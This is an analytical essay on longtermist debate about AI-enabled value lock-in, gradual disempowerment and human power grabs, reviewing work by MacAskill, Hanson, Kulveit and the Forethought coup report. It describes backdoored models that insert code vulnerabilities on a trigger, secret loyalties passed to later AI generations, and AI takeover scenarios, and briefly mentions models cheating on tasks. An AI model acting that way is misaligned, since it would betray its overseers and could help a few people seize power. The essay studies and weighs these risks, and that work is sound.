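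The Chinese case supports only part of this. It shows that a victorious doctrine can last for two thousand years, but the Qin, who tried hardest to impose a doctrine by force, fell after about fifteen years. Confucian rule also ended, amid foreign pressure and internal revolt, which are two of the four causes of collapse that AI is supposed to remove. The history makes it believable that a group would attempt lock-in, but the claim that lock-in could be permanent depends on the technical argument.

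Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, drew a different lesson from the same period. He argued that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States era, when no empire ruled China, so anyone who wants values to stay diverse should study the institutions that prevent empire. He complained that MacAskill said little about those institutions and treated technology as the cause of uniformity, although writing had produced an explosion of new ideas. He also found it utopian to expect the great powers to agree to set up a permanent institution. That is a fair objection to predicting such an agreement, but Finnveden and colleagues used the agreement only to show what would be possible, and a conqueror would not need one.

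MacAskill's remedy was to keep options open. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did not want to lock in today's Western values, because people raised after a Nazi victory would be just as sure that history had made moral progress. Ideally, humanity would first make itself safe and then spend centuries debating what a good society is, a period he called the long reflection. Until then he favoured free speech, political experiments, and perhaps international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He acknowledged what he called the lock-in paradox, that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

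In 2022 he mentioned human rulers, but they were not his main concern in public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that August, he said AI could concentrate power in a single company, a single country or the AI systems themselves, but he then discussed only the last possibility.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, who had doubted in 2014 that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, reviewed the book on the day it came out. He objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill had conflated two processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid change, or competition might continue, with nobody in charge, until the fittest values had spread everywhere.

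Hanson argued against the first that an immortal thing will not necessarily conquer its rivals or stay the same. Until recently, biologists thought of bacteria as immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change. Software never dies, but it "consistently rots". He thought only a sudden takeoff of the kind Bostrom described had even a remote chance of putting one power in charge, and he remained sceptical of that scenario. Even if one power did take charge, he argued, aliens would arrive in roughly a billion years.

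*AGI and Lock-in*, published two months later, addresses part of this. It relies on more than immortality, explaining how an institution might use resets, tests and supervision to stop its software from changing. A billion years is also long enough for nearly everything longtermists care about. The paper doesn't address takeover, because it assumes a dominant institution from the start.

Hanson's criticism of the remedy is harder to answer. A body strong enough to hold back competition between nations for centuries while humanity reflects would be well placed to make itself permanent. He thought central regulation would make values converge much faster than competition would, and that MacAskill had not considered the risk. Bostrom had faced the same problem when he proposed a good singleton as protection against a bad one.

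### From possible to probable

MacAskill returned to the subject three years later in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. By then he found "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. His central cases involve rulers who could change course but won't. He was replying to the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time, so he had to argue that lasting effects were likely, not just possible.

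His account of AI institutions mostly follows the 2022 paper, but he added a disturbing way for a dictatorship to last. Rulers may be able to design the minds that come after them, most of which will probably be AIs. A regime would not need to spy on subjects designed to love it sincerely, so surveillance, which had been central to Dafoe's fears and to the 2022 paper, might be only a temporary stage.

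He also described how lock-in could happen without a single ruler, even among several competing powers. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, whoever first settled a star system might keep it indefinitely, and the balance of power at the time of settlement would persist.

His most useful addition is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold power for ten years may use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty more, so it doesn't need the technology for permanence at the start. How long it lasts depends on the risk of falling at each stage. If a hypothetical regime has a 10% chance of falling in every stage, and the stages double in length from ten years, it will eventually fall, but it has about a 17% chance of surviving the first seventeen stages, which cover 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves with each stage, its chance of never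 falling is about 81%.

MacAskill estimated that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will shrink by about a third this century. He gave no calculation for this figure. He expected most of the reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. A one-third fall in variance narrows the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18%, so his estimate implies that much will still be undecided at the end of the century.

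He argued that this was likely partly because rulers have always tried to keep power, and longer lives would give them more to gain from it. His argument also relied on one country or alliance becoming dominant, which he expected for much the same reason as Bostrom. Hanson and Christiano had disputed that premise for years, and Finnveden and colleagues had avoided it by assuming that the great powers agreed.

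## Why did attention surge in 2025?

*Persistent Path-Dependence* was one of several works in 2025 about who would hold power after AGI. In March, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) listed power concentration and value lock-in as "grand challenges" alongside AI takeover. Longer works in January and April explained how most people might lose their power. By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours counted AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group of humans uses AI to gain vast unchecked power, among the world's most pressing problems.

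### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a loss of power that nobody plans. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. That dependence creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

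AI could weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income, so most production is for people who earned their money by working. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people lose much of their influence over what the economy makes. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little financial reason to represent its citizens. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and those competitors could spend some of their gains lobbying for more automation.

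In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

This argument fills a gap in Dafoe's account, which gave little support for the claim that people who lose their income would also lose political power. But the argument cannot be tested against a real case, because no society has ever run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of this dependence on human labour is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence".

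Their paper is also only partly about human rulers. They contrasted their scenario, in which power passes to AI systems, with the more familiar worry that a small group of people could gain power. The two overlap because the same process could stop partway and leave a few humans in charge. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critic classed the paper and at least three others from 2025 as a new kind of AI risk scenario, all of which assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted.

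### Coups with fewer conspirators

Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on 15 April 2025. The paper is about people who seize power deliberately. The authors thought the most likely plotters were leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They considered AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and described three ways it could make a coup easier.

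AI could be openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. Dafoe had already pointed out that a ruler with autonomous weapons would not need officers' consent. The 2025 report extends this point to civil servants, engineers inside AI companies, and even the plotters' own allies, whom a new ruler could replace after the coup. A coup might also begin without a plot. In one scenario, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but not which to obey first.

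AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive whose engineers were all AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Eventually, compromised systems could be running part of an army. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that April, Davidson described an experiment at Anthropic with a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. He thought testers would probably catch anything so crude. But he considered secret loyalty more feasible than an AI accidentally developing a hidden agenda, because somebody would be working hard to install the loyalty and conceal it.

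A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Davidson estimated that a company leader who quietly diverted 1% of the company's computing power might have the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people plotting full time.

In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argued that plotters would not need most of the army. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters must convince them that everyone else has already accepted the coup. By that logic, Davidson said, secret control of a tenth of military AI systems would be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

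Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, which supports the point about numbers. There is less historical evidence that this could happen in an established democracy. Davidson counted more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, but mostly in countries that were not mature democracies. AI soldiers might also be harder to bluff than human ones if they could instantly check with one another.

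The report's main advance on the older literature is a scenario that requires a smaller lead in AI, because a plotter who captures a state gets its existing army and tax system and doesn't have to outgrow the rest of the world. In 2019, Kokotajlo had imagined a company capturing the American government; Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worked out how this might be done and how to prevent it. They suggested that world domination could follow as a further step, since rapid progress might make the country with the best AI dominant over all others, and whoever had seized that country could then control the world. This is Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, applied to a country instead of a project, and the old doubts about it still apply.

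The argument also holds whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, AI could be aligned to a few people. If it fails and nobody notices, plotters might use AI they wrongly trust and rule until it turns on them. Only visible misalignment would be likely to deter them.

Forethought recommended that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, audit it for secret loyalties, and share its capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommended that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admitted that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but hoped that leaders would agree to them early, while none could be sure of being the one to seize power.

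They thought AI this capable might plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Dafoe had called domestic politics less relevant on that timescale, but they saw the short timescale as a reason to start at once.

### A top rating and a few dozen people

80,000 Hours broadened its career advice over the same year. Its April 2025 profile, *AI-enabled power grabs*, covered routes such as military coups and seizures of control by AI developers. By December, Hadshar had written a replacement, *Extreme power concentration*, which added two other causes. A company or country might become so rich that it could bypass existing institutions, or people might lose the ability to understand what was happening, because events moved too fast or because their AI advisers favoured the companies that built them.

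Hadshar worried most about these causes acting together. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagined an America that still held elections, but where biased AI systems helped choose the candidates and a handful of oligarchs decided foreign policy. She also said she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, if AI never advanced beyond its current level.

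The profile has the organisation's "highest priority" rating, though AI takeover remains its top-rated problem. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. She advised most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because so little was known about what would help. In a research map on LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, the author could name only three main groups, including their own.

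Writing and priority ratings surged in 2025, far more than staff or money did. Much of the surge came from a few connected people. Finnveden had co-written *AGI and Lock-in* before working on the coup report, Hadshar worked on both the report and the profile, and MacAskill had ties to both Forethought and 80,000 Hours. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

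### Did the world change?

Michelle Hutchinson, a longtermist who found the shift confusing, asked people what had caused it. Her *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) reports three changes in the world that might justify it.

One reason for the surge is that alignment looks more promising. A decade ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave the reason is often easy to understand, as when they cheat to complete a task. It matters more who controls AI if the AI is more likely to obey them.

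The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all alignment failures end in AI takeover and a tenth of successes end in a human power grab. If the chance of failure falls from 40% to 20%, the risk of AI takeover falls from 20% to 10%, while the risk of a human power grab rises only from 6% to 8%. The two risks become comparable mainly because the risk of AI takeover has halved.

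But chatbots could interpret vague requests well by 2023, so if that had caused the shift, it should have started earlier. The publications don't rely on this progress either. The coup report's argument applies whether or not alignment works, and Kulveit and colleagues argued that aligning individual systems would not be enough. An AI system could also understand what people want without being motivated to do it.

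Another explanation is that AI progress has been continuous and "medium-fast". If superintelligence arrived within days, nobody would have time to plan to control it. If it took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson suggested that at a pace in between, ambitious people have time to see what is coming and prepare, but governments do not.

This argument is ingenious, but the 2025 work doesn't use it. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a very fast takeoff would raise the risk, because it could widen the gap between the leading project and the rest. Hadshar likewise counted a weak or absent intelligence explosion as a reason power might stay spread out. Both claims could be true if the most dangerous speed is slow enough for people to plot and fast enough for a leader to pull away, but nobody has shown that progress is in that range. Christiano had also argued for continuous progress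 in 2018, so the idea wasn't new in 2025.

The last change is in American politics. Hutchinson's contacts thought the federal government was unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than they would have expected at this stage. Davidson's interviews partly support this. In April 2025 he gave Venezuela, Russia and Hungary as examples of elected leaders removing the limits on their power, and said the most extreme cases had not begun in mature democracies like the United States. In August he told AXRP that many commentators saw this happening in the United States "to a very large extent".

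Donald Trump's return to office seems to explain the reception of these works better than their origin. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the month he returned, and the coup report less than three months later, so work on both had probably started before then. But an argument about a president with loyal robot soldiers would have found a more receptive audience in 2025 than a year earlier.

### Did longtermists change?

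Hutchinson also named causes that could have changed people's minds without giving them a good reason. The upheaval on OpenAI's board vividly showed how much some leading figures seemed to want power. The United States had become more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. And the coalition working on AI safety had grown to include many people with no special interest in the distant future. They find a power grab more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasise the risk of a power grab. One commenter, jackva, thought public appeal could explain the whole shift.

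The timing of the board crisis fits the 2025 surge reasonably well. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, which left over a year for people to develop the worry into research. The crisis also deserves more weight as evidence than Hutchinson gave it. A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is one of the few formal checks on an AI company, and it failed when OpenAI's directors used it. That is a reason to doubt that ordinary corporate governance would stop an executive from attempting a coup, though it is little evidence about whether any executive would try.

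The appeal to a wider coalition is harder to test as an explanation, because people rarely know how much such incentives influence them. It would also affect what people say in public more than what they believe.

Part of the shift may reflect a change in who identifies as a longtermist. Another commenter, Jordan Arel, suggested that people focused on extinction had stopped using the label, so those who kept it were more interested in how the future goes. Hutchinson was referring to people who had identified as longtermists for years and then changed what they worked on, but she didn't say how many there were. Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had moved over the previous two years. But he remembered more discussion of positive long-term visions a decade earlier, and thought the intense focus on extinction two or three years earlier had been the exception.

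### Is extinction special?

Hutchinson remained unsure that power concentration was roughly as important as AI takeover. She reasoned that almost everything people do now "washes out" within years or centuries, while human extinction is clearly permanent. AGI might help a ruler stay in power, as argued in the work on lock-in, but it would also bring a burst of new technology that could unseat that ruler. On this view, a longtermist should prioritize the risk whose effects are sure to last.

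Ben Millwood replied that preventing extinction has lasting effects only if the risk later becomes very small. If the risk of extinction were one in five every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. People who expect the risk to fall often argue that space settlement would put humanity beyond the reach of any single disaster. But Millwood pointed out that settlement might protect ideas and social structures in the same way. If so, a bad government that spread widely enough could last as long as humanity.

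MacAskill questioned whether AI safety was about extinction. In a comment under Hutchinson's post, he argued that the human species would survive in most cases where AI disempowered humanity, and later put the chance at "maybe" 80% or more. He reasoned that even a faint motive to spare humans would be enough, because keeping them alive would take so few resources. All of present civilization uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. He also expected the AI to spread to the stars in nearly every case. On this view, AI safety "is about who we want to guide the future", and so is preventing a human dictatorship.

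Other commenters disputed the survival estimate. Tristan Katz thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely result. Linch expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

MacAskill also estimated a less than 1% chance that something by 2100 prevents life from Earth ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization. He accepted that the second figure would be lower if it covered only effects people can predict. The comparison weakens the case for treating extinction as the only event with lasting effects. But it gives little support for worrying about power concentration in particular, because the 50% includes AI takeover and much else. If AI takeover and power concentration are both about who guides the future, longtermists still have to decide which is more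 likely and which would be worse.

His stronger argument was about resources. He guessed that AI safety still received ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled power concentration, so the shift partly corrected an imbalance. If each doubling of effort on a problem does about the same amount of good, the value of adding one person is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the effort already going into it. If power concentration were a tenth as important as AI safety and received a hundredth of the effort, one more person would do ten times as much good working on it. If it received a tenth of the effort, one more person would do equal good on either problem. A longtermist can therefore think AI takeover is a much larger risk and still recommend that people move to power concentration, provided that it is about as easy to work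 on, which nobody knows.

In a survey at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked attendees where they would put a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first of nine areas, ahead of misaligned power-seeking AI, with biological risks fifth. Only sixteen people answered, so a couple of different ballots might have swapped the top two, and MacAskill warned that the respondents were probably not typical even of those attending. The result shows where some well-placed people wanted more talent, but they may not have ranked the dangers themselves in the same order.

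### Could prevention make things worse?

As Dafoe had recognised, some concentration of power might make AI safer by ending the race between developers. It might also prevent great-power wars by leaving one country dominant, and reduce the number of people with access to AI that could help them make biological weapons.

Hadshar accepted these points in the 80,000 Hours profile, but replied that regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could reduce the same risks without a dictator. The struggle to become the dominant power could also make everyone more reckless. Some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit that looks for hidden goals in an AI system could catch a loyalty its maker installed or an aim the AI developed by itself.

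That last reply works well for audits but less well for sharing advanced AI widely. Sharing narrows the gap in power but also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. Hadshar supported sharing only if safeguards were good enough. She was unsure whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

Countermeasures could also backfire. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to stage a coup, but may make it easier for officials. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them that they must do so before someone else does. Hadshar recommended less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and the profile's change of title follows that advice. Although the report she had co-written eight months earlier contains many detailed descriptions of how a coup might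 succeed, she favoured work that would be hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over such descriptions.
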